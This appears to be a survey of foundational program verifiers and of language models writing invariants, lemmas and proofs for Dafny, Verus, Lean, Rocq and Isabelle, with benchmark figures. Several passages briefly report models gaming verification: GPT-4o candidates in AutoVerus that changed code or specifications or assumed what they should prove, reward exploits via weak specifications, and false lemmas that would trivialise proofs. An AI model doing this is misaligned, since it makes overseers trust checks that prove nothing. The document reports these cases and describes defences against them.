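*Lessons from Building an Auto-Active Verifier in Lean* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues, 2026) reports that proof reconstruction takes three to five times the normal running time. The paper's tool, Veil, verifies models of distributed protocols and encourages users to stay within a logic that solvers can always decide. A typical Verus query mixes arithmetic with thousands of lines of background axioms, so its proof could be harder to replay. Shah and colleagues' timings suggest that Z3 can usually write its proofs in a reasonable time, but they don't show how many of those proofs a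 kernel could replay, or how quickly.

A replayed proof only confirms the formula that the solver received, so it can't reveal a mistake in the translation. Getting a theorem about the program requires joining the solver's proof to a certificate for the translation. Parthasarathy and colleagues designed both of their certificates to allow this. The translation from Dafny into Boogie would still lack a certificate.

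### Building the verifier inside a proof assistant

If the verifier is itself a library in a proof assistant, its verification conditions are ordinary theorems from the start. Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues, in *Velvet*, present a language of this kind in Lean, modelled on Dafny. The summing method looks much the same in it:

```
method SumTo (n : Nat) return (s : Nat)
  ensures 2 * s = n * (n + 1) do
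  let mut s := 0
  let mut i := 0
  while i < n
  invariant i ≤ n
  invariant 2 * s = i * (i + 1)
  decreasing n - i do
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
  return s

prove_correct SumTo by loom_solve
```

Lean expands this into a normal Lean function. Loom, the library underneath Velvet, then generates the verification conditions for entry, preservation and exit. A Lean proof guarantees that if the conditions hold, the program meets its specification, so users don't have to trust the verification condition generator. The `loom_solve` command tries to prove each condition with `grind`, a Lean tactic that borrows techniques from SMT solvers but produces a proof the kernel can check. If `grind` fails, the user can finish the proof with other tactics or call cvc5 or Z3.

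Velvet currently accepts those outside solvers' answers without proof, although Lean-SMT could reconstruct the proofs. So not every Velvet result is foundational, even though Velvet is written in Lean. Each answer accepted this way should appear as an extra axiom in Lean's axiom report.

In practice, few proofs may need the outside solver. Gladshtein and colleagues verified 27 small programs from the VERINA benchmark. For 26, `grind` was the only automated prover they used. The remaining program, which tests whether a number is prime, also needed cvc5 because it involves nonlinear arithmetic. Six of the 27 needed extra lemmas from the user, and the same six needed them in Dafny.

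Velvet took 3.67 times as long as Dafny on average. Two programs, at about 28 and 15 times Dafny's time, raise that average considerably, and without them the average for the other 25 is about 2.25. The six harder proofs were 4.9 times shorter in Velvet, mainly because Lean's libraries already contain many of the facts needed. For example, to verify a program that finds the majority element of a list, a Dafny user has to define how to count elements and prove that counts add up when two lists are joined, while Lean's standard library already has both the definition and the proof.

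By default, Velvet doesn't require programs to terminate. Gladshtein and colleagues show a square-root program whose loop adds one to i on each pass. Without that line, the loop runs forever, but Velvet still accepts the program because a program that never returns can't return a wrong answer. A one-line option makes Velvet require termination, and anyone who receives a Velvet proof should check that it is on.

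Veil also makes reconstruction of solver proofs optional. With reconstruction on, users trust Lean's kernel, the code that translates Veil's notation into Lean, and the Lean compiler that runs that code. A careful user can expand the notation and read the resulting Lean definitions and theorem statements, which leaves only the kernel to trust. Without reconstruction, users also trust the solver.

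Lean now has its own verification condition generator, the `mvcgen` tactic, for imperative code written in Lean's normal notation. It produces Lean goals, which `grind` or other tactics can prove without an outside solver. Gladshtein and colleagues note that Lean's built-in facilities don't support loops that may run forever or programs that make arbitrary choices, both of which Velvet allows.

Velvet, Veil and `mvcgen` verify programs or models written inside Lean. RefinedRust verifies actual Rust, including the `unsafe` code that Rust's compiler can't check. *Bringing Foundational Verification to Real-World Rust Code* (Gäher, Lafeychine and colleagues, 2026) describes how RefinedRust translates a function into a formal model of Rust in Rocq and then executes it symbolically, producing a Rocq proof. RefinedRust uses no SMT solver, and the user proves whatever the automation leaves unproved.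 For a function that finds the largest number in a list, the user had to prove one condition, which took two lines.

Gäher and colleagues applied RefinedRust to about 600 lines of ACE, an IBM security monitor that isolates virtual machines from each other. One function divides a page of memory into smaller pages. Its `unsafe` code is correct only if no two new pages overlap, and the proof has to show this by splitting ownership of the original page between them. As with Aeneas, users still trust the translation from Rust into the proof assistant.

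The projects differ most in how they treat the solver's answer:

| Project | No longer trusted | Still trusted, besides a kernel | Solver's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerusBelt | soundness of the rules for Verus's special types | Verus, library axioms, Rust compiler | believed |
| Verified Dafny subset | Dafny's VCG and compiler | the HOL4 definition of Dafny | no solver used |
| Boogie certificates | Boogie's main steps | the front end and Boogie's first steps | believed |
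| Viper certificates | Viper's translation into Boogie | Boogie, unless certified too | believed |
| VeriFast's Rocq scripts | VeriFast | model of Rust, copy of the program in the script | proved again from hints |
| Velvet | VCG | Lean's compiler | believed, if the user calls a solver |
| Veil | VCG | translation of Veil's notation | believed or reconstructed |
| `mvcgen` with `grind` | VCG | Lean's compiler | no outside solver |
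| RefinedRust | symbolic execution engine | translation into Rocq, model of Rust, Rust compiler | no solver used |

### Whether verifiers inside proof assistants can scale

Many tool builders have avoided proof assistants for practical reasons. Parthasarathy and colleagues argued in 2021 that building a verifier inside a proof assistant takes away the choice of programming language and makes it harder to run work in parallel or connect to ordinary editors. Several groups had proved verification condition generators correct by then, but nobody used those tools in practice. Jacobs adds that tools built inside Rocq, including RefinedRust, can't use SMT solvers for fast automation.

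Nezamabadi and colleagues point out, however, that the seL4 project made extensive use of a VCG embedded in Isabelle, so such a tool has worked on thousands of lines of real C. Still, the seL4 proof took years of manual work, and the VCG provided nothing like the automatic proving that Dafny users expect. The objection is therefore stronger when it concerns labour and speed than program size.

Pîrlea and colleagues reply that Lean has removed much of the practical difficulty. Most of Lean is written in Lean, and users can extend its syntax and proof automation. Veil therefore gets its parser, editor support and display of failed proofs from Lean. It can also call an SMT solver, which Jacobs says the Rocq tools cannot do. They also argue that conventional tools are moving in the same direction, adding poor versions of proof-assistant features because automation eventually fails and users need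 another way to finish the proof. Dafny and F* both have experimental support for interactive proofs with tactics.

Their measurements support part of the objection, though. Veil's solver-based proofs are more than ten times slower than those of Ivy, the most similar conventional tool. Ivy prints its queries to the solver as text. Veil has to rewrite a Lean theorem into a form the solver can read, and the kernel must check a proof of each rewriting step. This overhead takes up most of the time on easy problems. On their largest case study, where the solver had more to do, Veil took 160 seconds and Ivy took 50. Pîrlea and colleagues warn that anyone building such a verifier should expect to spend most of their time on performance.

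Lean's developers plan a faster simplifier, which should help. Pîrlea and colleagues also mention skipping the check of the generated proofs. That would be reasonable during development, but it would give up the guarantee if nobody checked the proofs later.

The evidence so far comes from small programs. Velvet's 27 benchmarks contain 618 lines of Lean, half of which are specifications, annotations and proofs. Velvet also can't yet handle objects that several parts of a program share and modify, so it can't verify a doubly linked list. Pîrlea and colleagues consider it an open question whether their approach would suit a language such as C, which treats memory very differently from Lean. RefinedRust handles that kind of code, but without a solver, and its 600 lines of ACE are far smaller than the systems people have verified with Dafny and Verus.

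## How do language models write invariants and annotations for SMT-backed verifiers?

A language model that writes annotations for Dafny or Verus usually works in a loop with the verifier. The model receives the code and its specification and writes invariants, assertions and lemmas. The verifier reports which conditions it couldn't prove, and a script sends that report back to the model with a request for a repair. The loop ends when everything verifies or the budget runs out.

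### One round on the summing program

Suppose the model receives the `SumTo` method with its specification but no annotations. Its first proposal covers only the bounds on i:

```
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n
```

Without an invariant about s, Dafny reports only that the postcondition might not hold. The model has to work out the cause for itself, and might try any of these as a second invariant:

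| Second invariant | Result | A state that shows the problem |
|---|---|---|
| `2 * s == n * (n + 1)` | false before the loop | n = 3, i = 0, s = 0 |
| `2 * s <= n * (n + 1)` | true before the loop, but a pass may break it | n = 3, i = 2, s = 6 |
| `s >= i` | proved, but the postcondition still fails | n = 3, i = 3, s = 3 |
| `2 * s == i * (i + 1)` | everything verifies | none |

The first guess is wrong because it copies the postcondition, which normally becomes true only when the loop ends, so the model has to replace it. The second is true in every real run, because a partial sum never exceeds the full one. But it also allows the state in the table, s = 6 when i = 2, which no real run reaches. One more pass from there raises s to 9 and breaks the invariant, because 18 is more than 12. An invariant like this is true but not inductive, and the usual repair is to strengthen it.

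### What a wrong invariant can and can't do

None of these wrong guesses would get a false claim past Dafny. Dafny assumes the invariant at the start of each pass and after the loop, but it must also prove that the invariant holds on entry and that each pass preserves it. The extreme case is `invariant false`, which makes the preservation and exit conditions trivially true because anything follows from a false assumption. But the entry condition becomes 0 ≤ n ⇒ false, which Dafny can't prove, so it rejects the program.

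The verifier also has to prove each assertion and lemma. A wrong annotation can make verification fail, and an unhelpful one can slow the solver until it times out, but neither can make a sound verifier accept incorrect code. This protection doesn't cover `assume` statements, which the verifier accepts without proof, or changes to the code or specification, so tools have to filter those out separately.

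Because wrong invariants are harmless in this sense, a tool can collect many guesses and use the verifier to filter them. The Houdini algorithm does this by deleting annotations that fail and rerunning the verifier until the rest hold. Given all four guesses from the table, it would delete the first and keep the last, which is enough for the proof. The number of verifier runs grows only linearly with the number of annotations.

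### Repairing an attempt or starting again

In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Faria, Trigo and colleagues measured how much the verifier's report helps models write annotations. They stripped the annotations from 110 Dafny programs, including the preconditions and postconditions, and asked models to restore them from comments and test code. Dafny also had to prove the tests' assertions from the restored specifications, which exposed many specifications that were too weak.

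In one experiment the models made up to five fresh attempts at each program. In the other, each new attempt started from the previous one and Dafny's error report. The best results came from running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 side by side and keeping the better output:

| Method | Solved on first attempt | Within five | Within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 50.9% | 57.3% | not tried |
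| Repair from Dafny's report | 47.3% | 94.5% | 98.2% |

GPT-4, from 2023, gained almost nothing from the error messages. It solved 29.1% of the programs within five fresh attempts and 30.9% within five rounds of repair. The repair loop therefore depends on a model that can work out the cause of a failure from the error message.

Faria and colleagues find that helper assertions and lemmas now cause more trouble than loop invariants in programs of this size, which average 23 lines of code. An earlier tool from the same group, which wrote only invariants, verified 92% of its test programs on the first attempt. In their statistical model, each additional helper in the human solution cuts the odds of success by about 44%, compared with about 7% for each additional line of code. The two programs that the paired models never solved needed 4 and 10 lemmas in the human versions.

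Repair also leaves unnecessary annotations, because models tend to add new ones without removing old ones. The repaired programs were 63% longer than the human versions. A clean-up program that deleted every line Dafny didn't need for verification reduced the excess to about 11%.

### Errors without a proof state

After each tactic, a proof assistant shows a person or a model what remains to be proved. An SMT-backed verifier shows only which condition failed. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *AutoVerus* that this makes it hard to tell whether a repair has brought the proof closer to completion.

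The number of errors Verus reports can rise even as a proof improves. If Verus finds a possible overflow or out-of-range array access inside a loop, it doesn't try to prove the loop's invariants, so fixing that error may reveal several new ones.

A timeout gives the model even less information, because the condition may be false, it may be true but need a lemma, or Z3 may have searched in an unlucky order. Timeouts also slow down checking. In experiments by Faria and colleagues, Dafny took an average of 9.7 seconds per check, but only 1.9 seconds excluding timeouts.

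Verus poses an extra difficulty because its annotations look like Rust but follow different rules. For example, a specification can't call an ordinary Rust function, and it often has to convert machine integers into mathematical ones. GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind AutoVerus, often got these details wrong.

### Expert advice for each kind of error

AutoVerus tries to make GPT-4o work the way human experts do. In the first of its three phases, the model drafts five sets of loop invariants, and the tool ranks them by how much Verus can prove with each. The tool also tries merging the drafts. In one case, one draft lacked a limit on the loop count and another lacked the length of an array, but the merged version verified.

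In the second phase, a series of prompts asks the model to check for common omissions, such as a fact from the precondition that the loop also needs. The third phase is the repair loop, which uses about ten prompts, each with advice on one type of error.

Yang and colleagues follow the third phase on a function that returns the first n Fibonacci numbers as 32-bit integers. Its precondition is that the nth number fits in 32 bits. The repairs went as follows:

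1. Verus rejected an invariant that the list always has length n. The model deleted it, because the list grows during the loop.
2. Verus then reported that an addition might overflow. The model added a bound on the sum, supported by a new lemma that Fibonacci numbers never decrease.
3. The loop now verified, but the lemma didn't. The model added two assertions to its proof, and Verus rejected one of them.
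4. After one failed repair, the model added the missing step, which was that each number is the sum of the two before it. It handled the smallest case separately, and everything verified.

AutoVerus succeeds on this task in about half of its runs. With up to three runs per program, it proved 137 of 150 small programs. Drafting alone was enough for 78 of them, refinement added 22 and repair added 37. Repeatedly prompting GPT-4o for up to ten minutes per program, with much of the same advice in a single prompt, proved 67. AutoVerus also discarded 326 of the 2,637 candidates the model wrote, because they changed the code or the specification or assumed what they should have proved.

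*EXVERUS*, an anonymous draft paper, reran AutoVerus with GPT-4o on 146 of the same programs, using a newer version of Verus, and AutoVerus solved only 39%. It had solved 81% in the first run of the original tests, so the number of runs can't explain the whole drop. The paper attributes the drop to the change of Verus version, which suggests that detailed advice about one version of a tool goes out of date quickly. Better models also need the advice less. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, AutoVerus solved 75%, while a plain repair loop solved 84%.

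### Counterexamples a model can use

The states in the summing table make each problem obvious, so a verifier that printed them would help a great deal. Z3 can sometimes supply such a state, but it is rarely usable for Verus programs. In an example from *EXVERUS*, a function finds the largest number in an array, and Verus couldn't prove that a loop iteration preserves the invariants. Z3 returned "unknown" for the 7,083-line query and produced a 3,130-line log, which described an array of 1,681 elements but left most of their values unspecified. Verus's developers have stopped supporting counterexamples because the counterexamples misled users.

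ExVerus, the tool the draft presents, instead asks the language model to write a much smaller query. The model describes only the failing condition, using the program's own variables, and may simplify the problem, for example by fixing the array's length at two. For the maximum function, Z3 returned an array containing −1 twice, with 0 recorded as the largest value so far. Since 0 isn't in the array, this state shows that the invariants don't require the maximum to be one of the elements already seen.

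The model may have written the query that produced a counterexample incorrectly, so ExVerus checks each counterexample to an invariant. It copies the loop body into a separate function, sets the variables to the counterexample's values, and runs Verus to check whether the invariant fails where expected. The model then judges whether the real program could reach that state. If it could, the invariant is wrong and needs replacing; otherwise, it needs strengthening. ExVerus generates several repairs and gives priority to the one that rules out the most counterexamples.

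With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the success rates were:

| Source of the tasks | Tasks | Plain repair loop | AutoVerus | ExVerus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVerus's benchmark | 146 | 83.6% | 75.3% | 88.4% |
| Programs translated from Dafny | 67 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| HumanEval programming problems | 68 | 29.4% | 27.9% | 41.2% |
| LeetCode programming problems | 28 | 25.0% | 14.3% | 28.6% |

ExVerus solves eight more programs than the plain loop on HumanEval but only one more on LeetCode. Most of the gain seems to come from checking the counterexamples and choosing the repair accordingly. When the experimenters removed those steps and just showed the model the counterexamples, it solved 29.4% of the HumanEval tasks, the same as the plain loop. The ExVerus draft overstates how well the method copes with deliberately obscured code. Its introduction puts success rates consistently above 73%, but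 with GPT-4o they were between 26% and 50%.

### Finding where an assertion is missing

Counterexamples are less useful when every annotation is true but the solver has failed to find the proof. The program may then need a helper assertion, often one that looks too obvious to state. In a digit-counting program from Yang and colleagues, the proof needs the assertion that the first i − 1 characters of a text are the first i characters without the last one. Verus applies many of its axioms about sequences only when an expression in the query triggers them, and the assertion supplies that expression.

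The model has to decide what to assert and where. *DAISY* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) separates these decisions for Dafny. The tool first uses fixed rules to choose a location from the error message. If an assertion failed or the solver timed out, the new assertion goes just before the reported line, and if a postcondition failed, it goes at the end of the block. A language model also suggests locations, because the error can appear some way after the point where the solver needed help. In one example, the missing assertion about an array had to come before a call that sorted it, but the error message pointed to a check after the call.

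The model then proposes up to ten assertions for each location, and Dafny tests them in parallel. The successful assertions can differ from those in the original proof. In one example, a person had asserted that elements 4, 5 and 6 of a sorted list are 10 and that element 7 is larger. DAISY instead succeeded with two assertions about the range that a search had returned.

Silva and colleagues tested the tool on verified programs from which they had removed assertions that the proof needed. These are the results with Claude Opus 4.5:

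| Assertions removed | Programs | Solved by DAISY | Solved when told the original locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 236 | 86.0% | 91.1% |
| two | 184 | 35.9% | 65.2% |
| all (at least three) | 28 | 21.4% | 50.0% |

If the two missing assertions were independent problems, the tool should have solved about 0.86 × 0.86 = 74% of the second group. It solved less than half that, partly because the assertions often depend on each other. The tool also pairs each model's first choice for one location only with its first choice for the other, second with second, and so on, so it can miss a working pair that it has already generated.

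Many of the remaining failed proofs needed simple facts about sequences, such as that a list equals its first element followed by the rest, but the model often tried something more complicated. With the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and the original locations, showing the model three similar repairs from other programs raised the success rate over all the programs from 41% to 50%, while three randomly chosen examples made almost no difference.

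### Writing the missing training data

Verus is young, so models have been trained on little Verus code. In 2024 Yang and colleagues found fewer than ten Verus projects on GitHub, compared with hundreds for each of Dafny, F*, Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that eight systems, with under 200,000 lines between them, make up almost all the open-source systems verified in Verus.

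Earlier projects tried to create more examples from existing programs. AlphaVerus translated 247 small Dafny programs into Verus, and SAFE obtained proofs for about 10,000 of 21,000 small Rust programs. Neither could produce more verified programs than the number of programs it started with.

VeruSyn, the method in the 2026 paper, has a model write the programs too. The researchers trained the model on prompts that each end with a Rust program to verify. They then gave it the prompt without the program, and the model continued the text with a program and its proof. They stopped when 95% of the output repeated earlier programs. For more variety, Verus experts wrote about a thousand examples based on chapters of the Verus tutorial, and the model produced thousands of variations on each. After removing duplicates and programs that Verus rejected, the researchers had 6.9 million verified programs.

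They also collected 4,557 records of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working through proofs and repairs, including its reasoning. They used both sets to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller open model. The table shows how many tasks each version solved when it could make up to 600 attempts, with repairs included:

| Model and training data | Proofs from real systems (560) | Small programs (150) |
|---|---|---|
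| Qwen, no extra training | 19% | 14% |
| Qwen, 6.9 million programs | 20% | 84% |
| Qwen, 4,557 records | 41% | 58% |
| Qwen, both | 49% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54% | 76% |

The millions of synthetic programs alone made almost no difference on real systems, but a few thousand records of a stronger model's work more than doubled the success rate. Real systems need different proofs. Their files average 947 lines, compared with 32 for the small programs, and fewer than a tenth of them use loop invariants. A method that is very good at loop invariants could therefore do badly on an operating system.

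The trained Qwen model cost $0.61 per system task, compared with $39.24 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This comparison favours Qwen because it allows hundreds of attempts and excludes coding agents. With a single attempt, Qwen solved 18% of the small programs, while Claude solved 46%. Earlier work found that coding agents, in which the model controls when to read files and run the verifier, improved Claude's proofs.

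### Learning from the verifier's verdict

Reinforcement learning doesn't need example proofs, because the verifier can score whatever the model writes. Tan used this approach in Dafny to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write both the code and the annotations. The model wrote eight solutions per task, and each scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did neither or broke the rules against cheating.

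Training then favours solutions that beat the average for the same task. Each solution's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions verify and six don't compile, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to write solutions like the successful ones. If all eight get the same score, the model can't learn from the task and the training program skips it, so a model that almost never succeeds learns slowly.

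In the first experiment, the average score on unseen tasks rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. This isn't a pass rate, since code that merely compiled earned partial credit, and many specifications were so weak that trivial code satisfied them. Tan then used a language model to screen 2,334 tasks for faithful specifications and reasonable difficulty, and kept 1,149. Training on these, with the verifier's feedback available between attempts, raised the share of tasks verified from 9.7% to 31.1%. The second result is smaller but better evidence that the model had learned to write verified programs. (The same thesis also breaks hard proofs into smaller ones recursively, but does so in Lean.)

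### Code and proof together in F*

Writing a proof for F* is a different task because the code and the proof are often the same text. For the summing program, the model would receive the type of `sum_to` and have to write the function's body. It wouldn't need a loop invariant, but if F* rejected the body, the code could be wrong or the solver could need a lemma, and the model might have to correct the code and add a lemma at the same time.

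Saikat Chakraborty and colleagues, including F*'s co-creator Nikhil Swamy, took up this task in 2024. According to Yang and colleagues, they used the large body of existing F* code to train small models and to find related examples to include in the prompt. AutoVerus could use neither method at the time because so little Verus code existed. Its task was easier in one respect, since it received finished code and only had to supply the proof. But it also had to stop GPT-4o from rewriting that code to make the proof easier.

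## How do language models write program proofs for a small kernel?

A model working in Lean, Rocq or Isabelle usually has to write reasoning that Z3 would find by itself for a Dafny program. But after each step, the proof assistant can show the model exactly what it still has to prove. Some researchers argue that this feedback makes proof assistants better suited to language models than solvers are.

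### Two failed steps on the summing program

Suppose a model is proving the Lean theorem `sum_eq`, that 2 × sum k = k(k + 1). Once it starts an induction, Lean shows this for the step from n to n + 1:

```
n : Nat
ih : 2 * sum n = n * (n + 1)
⊢ 2 * sum (n + 1) = (n + 1) * (n + 1 + 1)
```

The line marked ⊢ is the goal, and the lines above it list what the proof may use. If the model tries to apply `ih` immediately, Lean reports that it can't find `2 * sum n` in the goal, which contains `sum (n + 1)` instead.

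The model then unfolds the definition, which turns the left side into `2 * (n + 1 + sum n)`. Applying `ih` fails again, but now the model can see that it has to multiply out the brackets. After that `ih` works, and only algebra remains:

2(n + 1) + n(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 1 + 1).

Mathlib's `ring` tactic can finish the proof in Lean. Each error points to the next step, but a Dafny user would not have needed any of these steps, because Z3 does the algebra.

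The missing reasoning is much longer for most programs. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) verify a function that finds the only number in a list that occurs once, given that all the others occur twice. The function is a few lines long, but its proof takes more than 130 lines and needs six lemmas. One lemma shows that the program's filtering function finds as many copies of a number as Lean's library function for counting. Without it, the proof couldn't use the library's theorems about counting.

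Li and colleagues think models trained on mathematics do badly on programs because mathematical proofs share a vocabulary and a large library, whereas each program defines its own functions, and because hardly any published text explains how to prove a program correct.

### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Goedel-Code-Prover, a model with 8 billion parameters, works in two stages. In the first, it proposes lemmas and proves the main theorem from them, leaving the lemmas unproved. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem. A testing tool then tries each lemma on up to 1,000 random inputs, and the system discards the whole proposal if any lemma fails. Without this test, the model could make the main proof trivial by assuming a false lemma.

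A true lemma may still be no easier than the original theorem, so the system also scores each proposal. It counts the operators in a statement, such as "and", "for all" and calls to program functions. If the theorem has d operators and its lemmas have d₁ to dₖ, the score is

1 − D/d, where D = T · log(e^(d₁/T) + … + e^(dₖ/T)),

or zero if that is negative. T is a smoothing setting, and D comes out slightly above the largest lemma's count. The theorem about the list has 18 operators, and two possible lemmas have 7 and 8. With T = 1, D is about 8.3 and the score about 0.54. A "lemma" that merely repeated the theorem would score zero.

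In the second stage, the model proves the remaining lemmas one by one, revising each proof in response to Lean's errors.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 427 tasks from three benchmarks, and it proved 62.0%. Random testing showed that at least 47 of the tasks were false as stated, so the rate on the others was about 70%. On VERINA's 189 tasks, they also replaced parts of the system with off-the-shelf models:

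| Model that splits the theorem | Model that proves the lemmas | Tasks proved |
|---|---|---|
| none (whole proof at once) | Gemini 3 Flash | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Gemini 3 Flash | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Goedel-Code-Prover | 59.2% |
| Goedel-Code-Prover | Goedel-Code-Prover | 68.8% |

Most of the gain came with the change of procedure in the second row, before any special training. The same procedure raised the success rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B from 20.1% to 44.9%. Reinforcement learning added only one to three percentage points. The procedure uses far more computing than writing a proof in a single attempt. A single run of up to 30 minutes proved 29.1% of the VERINA tasks, and reaching 68.8% took 32 runs per task.

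### Searching the library

A proof may also depend on a library fact that the model can't name. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AutoRocq, in which an unmodified GPT-4.1 chooses at each step whether to try a tactic or query Rocq. The model can search for facts of a given shape, print a definition or check an expression's type. It is also given a tree of proved and open goals.

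In one task, AutoRocq had to prove that an integer between −9 and 10 must be 10 if its square is at least 100. It searched for facts of the form `_ * _ <= _ * _` and found a library lemma that relates the order of numbers to the order of their squares. Of its 59 attempted steps, 48 failed, but it finished in 157 seconds, while a human expert took 20 minutes.

Tu and colleagues took 641 lemmas from 131 C programs in the SV-COMP software-verification competition. Frama-C generated the verification conditions, and a language model supplied the loop invariants. The researchers tested those invariants but didn't prove them, so some of the lemmas may be false and the highest achievable score is unknown.

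AutoRocq proved 198 of the 641, or 30.9%. Copra, an earlier tool that also uses GPT-4.1 and Rocq's error messages, proved 179. AutoRocq also proved 12 of 60 lemmas about Linux kernel code, such as functions that copy memory or strings, and 18 when Tu and colleagues let it call CoqHammer, which passes goals to outside automated provers.

The reported gap over a tool called Rango is much larger, at 44.29% against 11.43%. But that comparison covers only 70 of the lemmas, and it runs Rango with GPT-4.1 instead of the model its developers trained for it. With its own model, Rango proved 139 of the full 641 lemmas, about 22%.

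### Writing seL4 proofs in one pass

In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a 7-billion-parameter model, AutoReal-Prover, to write a complete Isabelle proof, which Isabelle then accepts or rejects. The model receives no intermediate goals while it writes, because repeated queries to the proof assistant are slow in a project as large as seL4.

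AutoReal-Prover learned about proof goals during training. Zhang and colleagues took about 200,000 steps from existing seL4 proofs, along with the goals before and after each step, and had another model explain what each step did. AutoReal-Prover learned to write a similar explanation after every command. Isabelle doesn't check these explanations, and 94 of the 670 in AutoReal-Prover's successful seL4 proofs were wrong or irrelevant.

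AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts per theorem. It proved 37% with five attempts. It did worse on the theorems that connect the kernel's design to its C code, proving 13 of 46.

These results are less impressive than they first appear because the successful proofs average only two steps and the model received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. Someone proving a new theorem wouldn't have a finished proof to take them from. In a test on 105 of the theorems, the model proved 57 with this material and 24 without it.

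### General-purpose agents

Coding agents built on the latest models now do better than most of these specialised systems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested three agents on CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Each agent could see proof goals and errors, search Lean's libraries and follow written advice on Lean proofs. The agents had one attempt to write each program and prove that it met CLEVER's specification.

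The agents also flagged 80 of CLEVER's 161 specifications as wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. One common mistake was to write "P and Q" instead of "if P then Q". For example, no program can satisfy "the list is non-empty and the result is its maximum" when given an empty list. Two problems depended on unsolved questions in mathematics, one of them the Collatz conjecture.

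On the 78 problems that were sound, the results were:

| Agent | Model | Programs proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 (90%) |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4 | 72 (92%) |
| OpenHands | Kimi K2.5 (open weights) | 53 (68%) |

The agents also proved between 24 and 34 programs correct against specifications that were wrong. In CLEVER's original evaluation, which used older models and a ten-minute limit, the best system proved 14 of the 161 programs correct.

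*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's EasyProver, in which an agent can hand a lemma to a child agent, which can create children of its own. Each child starts with a fresh context, so it can spend dozens of steps on a lemma and return only the finished result. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. With Anthropic's Fable 5 and no extra training, EasyProver proved or disproved all 189 VERINA tasks. It also settled 597 of 600 verification conditions in NTP4VC, a benchmark drawn from industrial projects.

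Ganguly and colleagues therefore built harder tasks. A model wrote Rust solutions to LeetCode problems, Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about the translations. Proofs of these statements have to handle the details of real code. For the summing program, a proof would have to show that no addition exceeds 32 bits, as well as that the formula is right. EasyProver proved 1,054 of 2,000 sampled statements (52.7%) within 30 minutes each. Some of the agent's statements were meant to be false, so the other 47.3% may not all be failures.

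### Does seeing the goal help?

None of these studies directly tested whether visible goals help, which would require giving one model the same theorems twice, first with the goals visible and then with them hidden. Li and colleagues argue most fully that visible goals do help, because a solver that fails returns a timeout or an unhelpful counterexample, while Lean shows the open goals and which step went wrong. They don't test this argument, though they do compare their results in Lean with published results for Gemini 3 Flash in Dafny. In that comparison, the model, the search method and the computing budget also differ. Tan likewise gives the visible proof state as a reason for studying Lean, but doesn't measure its effect.

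AutoRocq provides more relevant evidence, because Tu and colleagues removed one component at a time. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version of AutoRocq | Lemmas proved (of 70) |
|---|---|
| complete | 31 |
| without its record of earlier proofs | 29 |
| goals as plain text, without the tree | 28 |
| without error messages | 27 |
| without library queries | 21 |

The model could read its goals in every version, so the table doesn't measure how much reading them helps. Differences of two to four lemmas could be chance. Only the library queries have a clearly large effect, and making more of them isn't always better. AutoRocq proved 26 lemmas when it searched after every error instead of after three. The gap between AutoRocq and Rango doesn't measure the effect of reading goals either, since Rango also reads the current goal before each step.

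AutoReal-Prover shows that a model can write short proofs without access to live proof goals if it is given the right lemmas. Its training used recorded goals, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version on the proofs alone for comparison.

The strongest evidence that interaction matters comes from comparing two papers. Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and other leading models write up to 128 complete proofs per CLEVER task, with no feedback, and none of the models solved more than 23.6%. Sosso and colleagues gave the same Opus model a single attempt as an agent, and it proved 104 of the 161 programs correct, or 65%. The agent wrote its own programs and could make them easy to prove, but the gap is large enough to suggest that working with the proof assistant helps a great deal. The comparison can't separate the effect of seeing goals from that of error messages, library search or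 the chance to try again.

Solvers also give useful feedback. In the Dafny experiments by Faria and colleagues, recent models solved far more programs when they used the verifier's report to repair their work than when they started over each time. Those programs were short. Visible goals may matter more in long proofs, where a bare failure could have many causes, but for now this is only a reasonable guess.

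### How much depends on frontier models

Most of the best results rely on expensive commercial models. Ryan, Erfan and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?*, tested six models that anyone can download and run. Each had one attempt at the same 100 theorems from 12 Rocq projects, with no feedback and a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) per answer. The totals for all 100 attempts were:

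| Model | Proved | Tokens written | GPU-hours | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 12 | 52,202 | 0.23 | misuse of the project's libraries or notation |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 5,930 | 0.13 | misuse of the project's libraries or notation |
| DeepSeek Coder V2 Lite | 1 | 36,193 | 0.20 | 93 syntax errors |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0 | 407,025 | 0.30 | 98 answers cut off |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0 | 118,996 | 0.15 | 60 syntax errors, 28 answers cut off |
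| GPT-OSS 20B | 0 | 307,349 | 0.12 | 59 answers cut off, 41 syntax errors |

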